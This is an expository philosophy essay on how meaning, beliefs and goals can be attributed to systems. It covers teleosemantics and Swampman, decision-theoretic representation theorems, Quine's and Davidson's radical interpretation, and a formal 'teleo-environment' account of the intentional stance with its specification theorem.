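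A theory of content that relies on functions of this kind is called *teleosemantic*. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, describes an animal in which a chance mutation makes some visual states correspond more closely to the edges of objects. The animal does better, its descendants inherit the mechanism, and the states come to be about edges. Without a standard of proper functioning, there would be no difference between representing an edge correctly and incorrectly.

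The hard case for the teleosemantic theory is Swampman, whom Donald Davidson imagined in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, the debris forms an exact physical duplicate of a living man. Swampman walks, talks and laughs just as the man would. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on this theory his inner states have no functions and are not about anything.

Lalor makes this less strange by imagining that he has a heart attack just as his duplicate appears, and that both clutch their chests. Something is wrong with Lalor because his heart is failing to do what hearts are for, but nothing is wrong with the duplicate in this sense, since the pump in its chest isn't supposed to do anything.

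Many philosophers still find it obvious that Swampman has thoughts, and take this to refute the theory. Millikan and Papineau reply that their theory is an empirical one, not an analysis of our everyday concept of thought, so it can overturn an intuition. Lalor adds that the intuition is so strong because, in the real world, anything that looks, walks and quacks like a duck is almost certainly a duck, and we have never had to deal with an exception.

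Lalor thinks Swampman could come to have thoughts. Suppose a duplicate starts to wave its hand just as Lalor waves away a fly. The duplicate will soon stop if there is no fly near it, but if there is one, its eyes will follow the fly and its hand will keep moving because the fly is there. Lalor claims that the states controlling its behaviour are by then about the fly. He thinks natural selection is only one way to bring a creature's states into harmony with its surroundings, and that in principle a single act could be enough.

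But this shortens the required history so much that the theory loses some of its distinctive content. A torpedo also keeps turning because its target is there, and it has been tracking the target for longer than the duplicate has been tracking the fly. Lalor's duplicate has many more abilities than a torpedo, but those abilities are part of its present behaviour, so if they explain the difference between the two, history explains little of it.

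To discover a selected function, an observer needs evidence about an animal's ancestors, perhaps from fossils or related species, and about which effects of a mechanism helped them survive. Testing the animal itself is not enough. With bacteria, she can watch selection happen because they breed so quickly.

### Learning from results

Fred Dretske also required a history, but one within a single life. On his view, an input has meaning for a system if the system has learned to respond to it because of what it indicates. When a puppy first hears a tin opening, the sound means nothing to it. After a few dinners, the puppy runs to the kitchen at the sound because dinner has followed it before. If a bath had followed instead, the puppy might now hide. The relation between the sound and dinner therefore helps explain why the puppy runs.

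This requirement excludes innate responses. If a monkey flees from the smell of a leopard without having learned to, the smell has no meaning for it in this sense, even though the monkey's life may depend on that response. Bennett's simpler kinds of registration don't require learning. Excluding every innate response seems too strict if we want to know what is significant to an animal, and not only what it believes.

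If Swampman burns his hand on a stove and avoids stoves from then on, he seems to have met the requirement by his second day. Lalor reports that Millikan and Karen Neander deny this because they think that, without an evolutionary history, Swampman cannot learn and can only go through a replica of learning.

They have a point, because learning from results requires some results to count as better than others. A result does not count as better just because it makes the behaviour more frequent, as Skinner's reinforcers do. A stiff hinge loosens with use, so the door swings more easily the more it has swung, but we would not call the swinging a reward. We could say instead that a burn is bad because it damages the body, but that relies on self-maintenance, and saying that pain has the function of preventing such damage relies on selection. Learning explains how the sound of a tin becomes significant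 to a puppy that already needs food, but not why the puppy's need for food counts as a goal.

The practical advantage of Dretske's requirement is that an experimenter can supply the history. She can play a tone to two groups of animals that have never heard it, follow it with food for only one group, and compare how the groups respond. She can then swap the groups' treatment and see whether their behaviour changes too. This test shows that an animal can learn, but to find out whether it learned a response it already had before the experiment, she needs to know something about its earlier life.

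### What the past adds to the evidence

Swampman and the man he duplicates would respond identically to every test we could give them. If an input's significance depends on selection or learning, the two differ in what is significant to them, but no experiment on their present behaviour can reveal this difference. The relations between present inputs and outputs are then only part of the evidence for significance.

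The two men are identical down to the last molecule, so we can't tell them apart by their chemistry either. They differ in the past events that produced their responses, so the meaning can't be found in the present physical events alone. When a system has learned its responses, those past events are its own earlier inputs and outputs, and an observer who had watched it from the start would have seen them all. Selection acted on the system's ancestors, so even a complete record of its own life would leave that out.

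We rarely have a record of how an animal's ancestors were selected or how the animal learned, but its behaviour is good evidence of that history. Chance almost never produces something that finds food, avoids predators and learns from its mistakes, so when we see a monkey do all this, we can infer that selection and learning shaped its behaviour.

Behaviour is weaker evidence of a system's own goals when the system is a machine, because a designer can produce the same behaviour. A torpedo follows its target well because engineers wanted it to, so its aim is at least as much evidence of their goals as of any goal of its own. Knowing how engineers built and adjusted a machine can therefore help settle whose goals its behaviour serves, even after we have tested everything it does.

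## Fixing beliefs, desires and word meanings together

Even when we are sure that somebody has goals of her own, one action doesn't tell us what they are. A woman who takes an umbrella may think it is going to rain, or she may think rain is unlikely but hate getting wet too much to risk it. If she explains herself, we can't learn anything from her words until we know what they mean, so their meaning is a third unknown alongside her beliefs and desires.

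### One choice and two unknowns

Decision theory lets us state this problem precisely. We represent the strength of an agent's belief by a probability between 0 and 1, and the strength of her desire for an outcome by a number, called its *value* or *utility*. To find an option's *expected value*, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by the probability the agent gives it, and add up the results. According to the theory, a rational agent prefers the option with the highest expected value.

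Suppose we offer Ada either an apple or a ticket that wins her a melon if it rains tomorrow, and she finds the two equally attractive. If we give the apple a value of 4 and getting nothing a value of 0, the ticket must also be worth 4 to her. She may think the probability of rain is 0.8 and value the melon at 5 (0.8 × 5 = 4), or she may think the probability is 0.4 and value the melon at 10 (0.4 × 10 = 4). Her indifference fits both explanations and countless others. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* describes this as the problem of determining belief and desire simultaneously.

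### Ramsey's way out

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey found a solution in 1926. *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief* quotes him as wanting a "purely psychological method of measuring belief". His method starts with an event that the agent considers exactly as likely to happen as not, and that matters to her only because of the prizes that depend on it.

A coin toss might be such an event for Ada. We offer her a choice between a melon if the coin lands heads and a melon if it lands tails, with nothing otherwise. If she thought heads more likely, she would choose the first. Suppose she is indifferent. Let *p* be her probability for heads, M the value of the melon and N the value of nothing. Then:

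*p*M + (1 − *p*)N = *p*N + (1 − *p*)M

This simplifies to (2*p* − 1)(M − N) = 0. Since Ada would rather have a melon than nothing, M − N isn't zero, so *p* must be 1/2. We have therefore found one of her beliefs without knowing how much she likes melons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* gives an equivalent derivation.

Rain would be a bad substitute for the coin if the prize were an umbrella. Even if Ada thought rain and dry weather equally likely, she might prefer winning an umbrella if it rains to winning one if it stays dry, because an umbrella is more useful in the rain. Ramsey called an event *ethically neutral* if it doesn't affect how much the person values the prizes.

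The coin can now separate our two explanations of her first choice. If the melon is worth 5 to her, a coin toss for it is worth 2.5, and she should prefer the apple. If it is worth 10, the toss is worth 5, and she should prefer the toss. We can find the exact value of the melon with a few more offers:

1. Ada is indifferent between the apple and a toss for a pineapple or nothing, so the pineapple is worth 8.
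2. She is indifferent between the pineapple and a toss for a fruit basket or the apple, so the basket is worth 12.
3. She is indifferent between the melon and a toss for the pineapple or the basket, so the melon is worth 10.

Since the rain ticket was worth 4, her probability for rain is 4/10, or 0.4. We chose the values of nothing and the apple, just as one chooses the zero and the size of a degree for a temperature scale. Other choices would change the melon's value but not the probability of rain.

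### What the theorems assume and deliver

Later theorists turned this method into *representation theorems*, which show that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, we can assign her probabilities and values such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected value.

The statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known theorem in 1954. His agent ranks all possible *acts*, where an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. The ranking must be complete and consistent. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, only the other states may affect which act she prefers. An outcome must have the same value in every state, and the agent must be able to divide the states into ever less probable ones. Her ranking then determines exactly one set of probabilities, and it determines her values except for the choice of zero and unit. This result depends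 on the assumption that an outcome's value is the same in every state. If an umbrella may be worth more in the rain, we can again explain the same choice by a lower probability of rain and a higher value for the umbrella when it rains.

Savage's approach requires infinitely many states, and *Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision Making* suggests that it may be harder to use in experiments than an approach that allows any number of states. *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility* (Davidson and Suppes, 1956) proposes axioms closer to what happens in a laboratory.

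The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory that doesn't use gambles. Their agent ranks propositions by how welcome it would be to learn that they are true. The main condition is that when *s* and *t* can't both be true, the value of "*s* or *t*" is the average of their values weighted by their probabilities. Ada learns nothing from "My sister will visit or she won't", so we give it a value of 0. Suppose the news that her sister will visit has a value of 6 for Ada, and the news that she won't has a value of −2. The weighted average must be 0, so if *p* is the probability of a visit, 6*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 0 and *p* = 0.25. The news that her sister won't visit is only mildly disappointing because Ada already thought a visit unlikely.

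This theorem determines an agent's probabilities and values less precisely than Savage's does. We could instead say that Ada gives the visit a probability of 0.4, values it at 3.75, and values its absence at −2.5. The average is still 0. To extend this alternative to her other attitudes, we multiply the probability of each proposition by 1 + *v*/10, where *v* is its old value, and divide *v* by the same number. As long as every old value is above −10, all her preferences stay the same.

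The two versions attribute different beliefs to Ada. Suppose she gives a bus strike a probability of 0.3 and doesn't care whether it happens. The conversion doesn't change that probability, so she thinks a strike is more likely than a visit on the first version and less likely on the second. Such alternatives exist if there is a limit to how good or how bad things can be for her. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, finds the looser result appropriate because it resembles the indeterminacy he expected in interpreting language.

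Lyle Zynda raised a more general objection in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000). Preferences that fit the theory also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we assume that the agent maximises expected utility. For example, we could say that Ada's degree of belief is the square of what we have been calling her probability, and that she takes its square root when she weighs her options. She would then believe in rain to degree 0.16 and in no rain to degree 0.36, which don't add up to 1, but she would make the same choices.

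*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* discusses whether such alternatives are rival psychological models or different notations for one model. The squares look like a different notation, since they keep her beliefs in the same order of confidence. The alternative with the bus strike changes that order. Zynda's objection still matters to anyone trying to show from preferences alone that people's degrees of belief ought to be probabilities. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that theorists often use representation theorems for this purpose, as well as to say what degrees of belief are.

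### Choices for small change

In an early experiment, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered Harvard students and National Guardsmen bets that they could accept or refuse. From their choices, they calculated how much each subject valued money, assuming that subjects' degrees of belief matched the true odds. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, objected that one could equally assume that people value money in proportion to its amount, and use the same choices to calculate their degrees of belief. They also thought that choices about whether to bet would be distorted if people enjoyed or disliked betting itself.

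In the researchers' own experiment at Stanford, subjects chose between two gambles. One gamble might be to win 5 cents if a chance event happened and lose 10 cents if it didn't, and the other to win 16 cents or lose 22. The researchers gave a loss of 4 cents the value −1 and a gain of 6 cents the value +1, then looked for sums with the values −5, −3, 3 and 5. For instance, if a subject was indifferent between a certain loss of 4 cents and an even chance of winning 6 cents or losing some larger sum, the larger loss had the value −3.

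The researchers can then use the numbers to predict preferences they haven't yet observed. An even gamble between the sums worth 5 and −5 should be exactly as attractive as one between the sums worth 3 and −3. If it isn't, the numbers don't measure value on a scale with equal intervals. Davidson and colleagues concluded that such measurement is possible for some people in suitable circumstances. They treated each subject as a separate experiment and made no claim about people in general.

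In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, Davidson and Marschak (1958) took up the further difficulty that people don't always make the same choice from the same options. Suppose somebody chooses an apple over a pear, a pear over a plum and a plum over an apple. We could conclude that her preferences are inconsistent, that she changed her mind between choices, or that she understood one of the offers differently from us.

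Looking back, Davidson thought that tests of decision theory rarely show perfect consistency but show few absurd deviations, and that one can often explain the deviations away persuasively. He compared the theory to the measurement of length. If one stick is longer than a second, and the second longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. If this failed even once, we would not be justified in speaking of lengths at all.

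The comparison explains why we are reluctant to give up the theory, but the theory can still be tested. An experimenter can hold the offers constant, work quickly and assume that tastes don't change within the hour, much as Bennett required an animal's desires to change slowly. The experimenter must still assume that the subject understands the offers as the experimenter does. Davidson thought experimental results had repeatedly challenged this assumption, and he came to believe that a theory of choice needed a theory of meaning.

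### Translating from scratch

The American philosopher W. V. Quine had already asked how we could discover meanings without relying on any we know. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist working without an interpreter among people whose language is unrelated to any known one. He called her task *radical translation*. When a rabbit runs past and somebody says "Gavagai", she guesses that this means "rabbit". She then tests this guess by asking "Gavagai?" in various circumstances and noting when people agree or disagree.

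Quine defined the *stimulus meaning* of a sentence for a speaker as the sensory stimulations that would make him assent to it and those that would make him dissent. This improves on Carnap's suggestion about the word "Hund". If Karl says yes to "Hund?" because he mistakes a fox for a dog, the fox has stimulated his senses as a dog might, so we don't have to conclude that his word applies to foxes.

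But stimulus meaning doesn't settle what "gavagai" refers to. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage of a rabbit's life. The linguist can't point to one without pointing to the others. She might point first to an ear and then to a foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A yes seems to rule out the parts, but only because she assumes she knows the word for "same". A rival linguist could translate that word as "belongs with", and the answer would then be true of two parts of one rabbit.

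Quine concluded that two incompatible translation manuals could both fit everything people are disposed to say, and that neither would be uniquely correct. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes this as a limit on what there is to know about meaning, as well as on our methods of finding out. Quine didn't think every translation was acceptable, though. If a translation makes people say startlingly false things, he advised the linguist to suspect the translation first.

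### Belief and meaning

Davidson called his version of the task *radical interpretation*. He started from the sentences a speaker holds true and the objects and events that make him do so, whereas Quine had started from stimulations at the speaker's senses. Whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on both what it means and what he believes, so the problem resembles the one about Ada. A man who says "Es regnet" whenever it rains may mean that it is raining and be right, or he may mean that it is dry and be wrong every time. *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) argues that a theory which doesn't presuppose the speaker's beliefs must work out his beliefs and meanings together.

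Davidson relied on the *principle of charity*, under which we interpret a speaker as largely rational and as having beliefs that we consider largely true. This rules out interpreting someone as always wrong about the weather. The principle doesn't require agreement on everything. Agreement about what everyone can see counts for more than agreement about what is hidden or poorly observed, and agreement about general laws usually counts for more than agreement about single cases.

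We also have to tell mistakes apart from differences of meaning. Suppose a learner points at a bull and says "That's a cow." She may have mistaken it for a cow, or she may use "cow" for both sexes. Davidson suggests looking at how she uses related sentences, such as "That's an udder." If she regularly treats udders as a reason to say "cow" and withdraws the word when she sees that the animal has none, she has probably made a mistake. The evidence is stronger if she also learns to say "I thought it was a cow." We could not discover these connections just from a record of when she says "cow", however long it was.

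A speaker can produce indefinitely many sentences, so a list of their meanings would never be complete. Davidson adapted the logician Alfred Tarski's method of defining truth for a formal language. The resulting theory has a finite set of rules for words and ways of combining them, from which we can derive a statement of when each sentence is true. For example, "The coffee is ready" is true if and only if the coffee is ready. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that such a theory models a significant part of what someone who understands the language knows.

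### Davidson's unified theory

In a paper of 1980, Davidson combined this approach with Jeffrey's decision theory. His evidence consisted of facts about which of two sentences an agent would rather have true. An interpreter could in principle learn such facts without understanding either sentence. From them he hoped to derive probabilities, values and meanings, in the following order:

1. Find the words that work like "not", "and" and "or".
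2. Use Jeffrey's method to calculate how probable and how desirable the agent considers each sentence.
3. Look for patterns of inference that reveal words such as "all", "some" and "is identical to".
4. Interpret sentences about the immediate surroundings by noting which events make the agent more or less confident of them.
5. Interpret more theoretical sentences by noting what the agent counts as evidence for them.

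The first step is the most surprising because it extracts logic from preferences. In Jeffrey's theory, a sentence and its negation can't both be preferable to a logical truth. Davidson restated this rule using only the connective "not both", written *s*|*t*. The other connectives can be defined from it, and *s*|*s* is equivalent to "not *s*". Let B be (*t*|*u*)|((*t*|*u*)|(*t*|*u*)), which is a logical truth if "|" means "not both". Under this rule, an agent who prefers *s* to B must like B at least as much as *s*|*s*, and an agent who prefers B to *s* must like *s*|*s* at least as much as B.

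An interpreter who doesn't know what "|" means can check whether it obeys this rule. If it meant "and", B would amount to "*t* and *u*", and *s*|*s* would amount to *s*. The rule would then require an agent who prefers *s* to "*t* and *u*" to like "*t* and *u*" at least as much as *s*, which is impossible, so a single such preference shows that "|" doesn't mean "and". Davidson argued that if the rule holds for all sentences and the agent isn't indifferent to everything, "|" can only mean "not both". He credited Stig Kanger with showing him why an earlier version failed. Rabinowicz, in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, traces this exchange and thinks radical interpretation still faces serious difficulties.

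Fodor and Chomsky complained that the theory ignores most of what linguists use as evidence and misdescribes how children learn to speak. Davidson replied that he wasn't trying to describe linguists' practice or children's learning. He wanted to show that simple preferences could in principle reveal an agent's beliefs, desires and word meanings. He admitted that real interpreters never have enough evidence to use his method and always have other kinds, including assumptions about what people tend to want. Even in principle, the method requires an agent who is a perfect logician and whose preferences satisfy Jeffrey's conditions, so an interpreter has to rely on charity where real people fall short.

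### Lewis and Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asked how the physical facts about a man called Karl determine what he believes, wants and means. He assumed that we know all of these facts, including Karl's history, his inner workings and what he would do in other circumstances. Lewis proposed six constraints, taken from what everyone already assumes about persons.

| Principle | What it requires |
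|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and wants what he ought to, given his life history. |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for his bodily movements. |
| Truthfulness | He tries to say what is true in his language and expects the same of others. |
| Generativity | Finitely many, preferably simple, rules give the meanings of his sentences. |
| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes. |
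| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or ours. |

Under Lewis's principle of charity, we should attribute to Karl the mistakes we would have made with his evidence, and allow for differences his upbringing may have produced, such as a taste for raw eel.

Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from everything he does, treating speech as one kind of behaviour among others, and then to work out what his words mean. He thought Davidson relied too much on language as evidence of belief and too little on other behaviour. If Lewis's order is right, an animal that never speaks can have beliefs.

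Davidson argued that to have a belief, a creature must understand that it could be mistaken, and that it gets this idea only by communicating with others. If we train an octopus to choose a "W" and it later chooses a "V", we may call this an error, but the octopus may be sorting shapes differently from us. Bennett's test for the animal that snapped at windblown bark can show that an animal got something other than what it wanted, but not that the animal understands this. However, Davidson's argument that belief requires such understanding is less secure than the evidence that animals act on information.

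Lewis also qualified his own account in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), where he called his original question "unduly individualistic" because it treated Karl as if he were the only one of his kind.

### Reassigning every word

Even with all these constraints, we may not be able to determine what individual words refer to. Quine, Davidson and Hilary Putnam discussed versions of the *permutation argument*. For example, a language might be used to talk about a dog, a cat and a bird. In the second interpretation below, we replace the dog with the cat, the cat with the bird and the bird with the dog, wherever they appear.

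| Word | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Rex" | the dog | the cat |
| "Tib" | the cat | the bird |
| "Pip" | the bird | the dog |
| "barks" | true of the dog | true of the cat |
| "has fur" | true of the dog and the cat | true of the cat and the bird |
| "chases" | the dog chases the cat | the relation holds from the cat to the bird |

"Rex barks" is true on both interpretations. On the usual one, "Rex" names the dog and "barks" is true of the dog, and on the other, "Rex" names the cat and "barks" is true of the cat. "Rex chases Tib" is also true on both, while "Pip has fur" and "Everything has fur" are false on both. Every other sentence of the language also keeps its truth value, because we have changed what the names refer to and what the predicates are true of in matching ways.

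Silencing the dog wouldn't rule out the strange interpretation, because we can define the new "barks" so that it is true of the cat exactly when the dog barks. "Rex barks" then becomes false on both interpretations as soon as the dog stops. The speaker's other behaviour doesn't help either. If she says "I'll feed Rex" and feeds the dog, we can reinterpret "feed" in the same way.

Lewis thought it undeniable that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not settle what their parts mean. Davidson considered this harmless, since he needed reference only to derive the truth conditions. But many philosophers believe that "Rex" really refers to the dog, and they have looked for something that makes it so.

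One reply appeals to causal contact. The speaker learned the name in the dog's presence and uses it because of her dealings with the dog. Putnam objected that we can reinterpret the word "cause" along with all the others. Defenders answer that the causal relation itself connects the name to the dog, however we interpret the word. This seems right, because an interpreter can observe that connection without first interpreting the speaker's word "cause".

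Causal contact with a dog doesn't by itself settle what "Rex" refers to, because light from the dog and the stimulation of the speaker's eyes also cause her to say it. Davidson tried to pick out the right cause by adding a second person. If two people see the same lion and each sees the other hide, the nearest cause their reactions share is the lion, since they don't share nerve endings. He called this *triangulation*. It explains why we talk about lions and not our eyes, but it doesn't distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, because these are in the same place and two people can see both.

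In the 1980s Lewis gave another reply. Some properties are more *natural* than others, because things that share them resemble each other in ways that matter to how the world works. Being a rabbit is more natural than being an undetached part of one, and barking is more natural than being a cat while a certain dog barks. On his view, the correct interpretation assigns natural properties to words as far as the speaker's use of those words allows. This handles both problem cases, but it assumes that the ranking of properties is a fact about the world itself. A more modest justification is that natural interpretations are simpler and let us predict how a speaker will use a word in a new situation. That gives us a reason to prefer them, though it doesn't show that the alternatives are false.

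### Whether charity can turn out to be wrong

Davidson treated charity as a condition that anything must meet to have beliefs, rather than as a guess about people that evidence might refute. If we say that a man believes rabbits are made of brick, live underwater and are larger than houses, at some point we no longer have any reason to say that his beliefs are about rabbits.

McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that ascribing beliefs doesn't require charity. If it did, no believer could be mistaken about nearly everything, and traditional doubts about the external world would not arise, which McGinn finds absurd. This objection wouldn't persuade Davidson, who accepted that general scepticism is unintelligible. But it does show how strong his principle is, because charity can rule out massive error only if it is a condition on belief itself, and not just a sensible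 way to begin an interpretation.

Lewis held that, by definition, something counts as a person's system of beliefs, desires and meanings only if it more or less fits the constraints. He treated it as an empirical claim that nearly every human being has such a system. Karl could be an exception, for example if the sounds he made had no stable connection with his surroundings or with anything else he did. But this test is only as strict as the constraints on his desires, because any deterministic rule of behaviour fits some goal if we can choose the goal freely.

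How much charity to apply is also an empirical matter, as with Stich's boy at the lemonade stand. Researchers who infer what an irrational agent wants have to decide whether to attribute its behaviour to its goals or to faulty reasoning. Lewis's version of charity handles such cases better than a rule that only maximises agreement.

Davidson saw a limit to interpretation that more evidence would not remove. An interpreter has to describe another person's thoughts in her own sentences, using her own sense of what is reasonable, and she can't check that sense against other people's without relying on it again. Two people measuring a stick, by contrast, can check their numbers against a common standard. Interpreters with different standards can still compare their predictions. If one thinks Karl has contradicted himself and the other thinks he has changed the subject, they can ask him another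 question and see which of them expected his answer.

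## Formal conditions for reading a system as an agent

If we can choose the goal freely, we can find one that fits any fixed rule of behaviour. Simon McGregor, Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and a researcher who publishes as timorl state this point mathematically. They ask when we can treat a system *as if* it had beliefs and goals without contradicting ourselves, and they leave open whether a true agent needs something more. Someone who is sure that a thermostat has no goals can still ask in what sense it behaves as if it had them.

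### A policy and an imagined environment

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, describe a system entirely by its *policy*. At each time step, the system produces one of finitely many outputs and receives one of finitely many inputs. The policy gives the probability of each next output after every possible history of inputs and outputs, including histories that never occur. An observer who knows the policy therefore knows the probability of every result in every experiment on the system's behaviour. No real observer knows this much, but if two interpretations both fit the whole policy, no further behaviour would decide between them.

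The observer then imagines a *teleo-environment* (from the Greek *telos*, a goal), which receives the system's outputs and supplies its inputs. At every step, the teleo-environment also produces a signal of success or no success, which the system can't see. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher chance of achieving at least one success in it.

If a system's policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, the attribution is *permissible*, meaning we can say without contradiction that the system believes its surroundings work like the teleo-environment and that it wants success. The real surroundings may be quite different, since an agent can act sensibly on false beliefs. The teleo-environment combines the belief and the goal, so we can vary both, whereas researchers who infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour usually assume they already know its environment.

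These attributed beliefs are less fine-grained than ordinary ones. Somebody can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. A teleo-environment can't distinguish these beliefs, because they are true in exactly the same circumstances. It therefore misses the feature of belief behind Chisholm's third test, that replacing one description of a thing with another can make a true statement false.

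### Two readings of one device

A hypothetical device sits on a track with a light at each end. At every step one light flashes, and the device then moves towards it. Before the first flash, it moves left. Its inputs and outputs are "left" and "right", and its policy is to repeat its last input.

We could say that the device is looking for food. In this teleo-environment, the lights flash at random. Half the time there is food at the end where a light last flashed, and there is never food at the other end. We treat the left light as having flashed just before the first move. After each step, there is a one in ten chance that the food runs out for good. The device can't tell whether it has found any. If V is its chance of finding food at least once, then V = 1/2 + (1/2 × 9/10 × V), which gives V = 10/11, or about 91%.

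We could also say that the device is trying to pass a test of whether it repeats its last input. Again the lights flash at random. Each correct move has a 1/2 chance of bringing success, but after its first wrong move the device can no longer succeed. A device that makes three correct moves and then a wrong one has a 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 chance of failing all three times, so its chance of success is 7/8. A device that never makes a wrong move is certain to succeed eventually.

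| Policy | Chance of finding food | Chance of passing the test |
|---|---|---|
| Always repeats its last input | 90.9% | 100% |
| Makes one mistake, on the fourth move | 90.1% | 87.5% |
| Tosses a coin before every move | 76.9% | 33.3% |

Repeating the last input is the only optimal policy in either teleo-environment, so both attributions are permissible. Most people would find the first more sensible, but the device's behaviour doesn't support that preference.

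For a policy to be the only best one, success must be uncertain. If food were always there after a flash, the device would be sure to have some after one move, and nothing it did afterwards could lower its chances. Every input must also remain possible. If the right-hand light never flashed, the device's policy for responding to it would make no difference.

### The specification theorem

We can set such a test for any *deterministic* policy, meaning one that never chooses its next output at random. We build a copy of the policy into a teleo-environment, keep every input possible, and allow success only before the first departure from the policy. Any different policy must depart from the original after some history that can occur, so the different policy's chance of success is below 1.

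*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) uses this construction to prove that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment. The paper sets the chance of success at 3/4, and the signal arrives at the same moment as the output, so even a wrong move can coincide with success. These differences change the figures in the example but not the result.

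They also prove the converse, that only deterministic policies can be uniquely optimal. Suppose a device tosses a coin once and follows one rule on heads and another on tails. If the first rule has a 60% chance of success and the second has an 80% chance, the device has a 70% chance and would do better by always following the second. If both rules have a 70% chance, so does the device, and if the device is optimal, both rules are too. We can split any random policy into others in this way, so a random policy can be optimal only if other policies are too.

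Together these results form the *specification theorem*: a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic. The theorem resembles the classical representation theorems, but it starts from behaviour instead of preferences and allows far more varied interpretations.

The theorem is a problem for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by their behaviour alone, because a system's behaviour needs no special features to match that of an ideal agent. A stone that lies still whatever happens to it has a deterministic policy, so there is a teleo-environment in which lying still is the only optimal behaviour. The same reasoning applies to a monkey that makes one movement whenever it detects one smell. McGregor and colleagues call the theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for this reason.

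We made up the stone's beliefs to fit its behaviour, as with Dennett's lectern. But we can't object that the interpretation would fail in a new situation, because we built it from everything the stone would ever do.

The theorem doesn't let us exclude random systems either. Every policy is optimal in a teleo-environment where success never occurs, so every system has at least one permissible attribution, even if it is useless. If we required unique optimality, we would count the stone as an agent and exclude any person who sometimes chooses differently between the same options, as subjects in choice experiments do.

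The leopard test still works because it compares two specific generalisations that predict different things, rather than checking whether *some* goal fits the monkey's behaviour. So a positive result supports the claim that the monkey avoids leopards over the rival claims we have tested, but not over others. The attribution we built for the stone is also a poor explanation, since the supposed belief contains a complete copy of the stone's behaviour. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such attributions would often be useful, but their framework only separates permissible attributions from impermissible ones and has no way to rank them.

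### Updating on not having succeeded

A good interpretation should also tell us how a system's beliefs change as it receives new inputs. Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of whatever made the new input likely, is almost right, but McGregor and colleagues show that we must also update on the system *not having succeeded yet*, even though it can't see the success signal and may have succeeded. They call this *value-laden filtering*, where filtering is the usual name for keeping track of a changing situation by updating on each new observation.

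One example has two steps. The system succeeds on the first step with probability 0.9 and enters situation X. Otherwise it fails and enters situation Y. It can't tell X from Y. Output A brings success only in X, and output B only in Y.

| Second output | Chance of success on the second step | Chance of at least one success overall |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 |

The best policy is to produce B, because A can only bring a second success, which is worth nothing. After an ordinary Bayesian update, the system would be 90% sure that it was in X, and an agent that believed this and wanted a future success would produce A. If we also condition on the system not having succeeded yet, only Y remains possible, and B is the right output.

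Value-laden filtering can produce odd descriptions of people. Suppose a woman emails an application and can't find out whether it arrived. She thinks it probably did, but she posts a paper copy in case it didn't. The copy matters only if the email was lost, so the rule implies that she is certain it was lost.

McGregor and colleagues also offer a way to avoid this. We can rewrite any teleo-environment so that success occurs at most once, without changing any policy's chance of at least one success. Ordinary Bayesian updating then works. We can then describe the woman as fairly confident that the email arrived, with nothing more to gain if it did. This is much closer to what she would tell us, but both descriptions fit her behaviour. As with Ada and the melon, we can explain the same choice by a different belief or by a different view of what is at stake.

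The proof that updating works relies on a version of *Bellman's principle*, that the rest of an optimal plan must itself be optimal. Suppose that after some history a system could improve its chances by continuing differently, assuming it had not yet succeeded. Then its policy was not optimal, because we could build a better one by following the old policy up to that history and switching to the better continuation.

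### Where limited memory breaks the rule

This proof assumes that the system could have switched. A system with too little memory may be unable to tell when to switch.

McGregor and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the *absent-minded driver*, a puzzle that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997. A driver on a motorway with endless identical exits needs to leave at the second one, but can't remember whether she has passed any. She fails if she never turns off, and she also fails if she always turns off, because she leaves at the first exit. If she turns off with probability *p* at each exit, her chance of success is (1 − *p*) × *p*, which is highest, at 1/4, when *p* is 1/2.

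For drivers without memory, no other policy does as well as this random one, so the specification theorem doesn't always carry over to systems with limited memory.

The rule for updating fails too. Once she has passed the first exit, the updated belief would be that the next exit is the right one. Another driver without memory who turns off 99% of the time would now have a 99% chance of success. Our driver still turns off only half the time, so she is no longer optimal even among forgetful drivers. We therefore can't attribute the updated task to her at this point, even though we could attribute the original task to her at the start of the journey.

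This failure can occur without randomness. In another of their examples, a device must press a start button once and from then on copy its last input, but it has only as many memory states as there are possible inputs. Doing this perfectly would take one state for each input and another for the start, so the best device is deterministic and fails to copy one of the inputs. Once it has pressed the button, it isn't optimal for the updated task, because a device of the same size that hardly ever presses the button could copy almost perfectly.

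Because every animal and computer has limited memory, we may be able to interpret one as doing the best it can at a given moment, then find that the natural continuation of this interpretation fails a moment later. McGregor and colleagues found that updating the interpretation is sure to work if, after any history that two available policies share, the system can switch from one to the other. Devices with a fixed number of memory states don't meet this condition if they have more than one possible output.

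### Beliefs assigned to inner states

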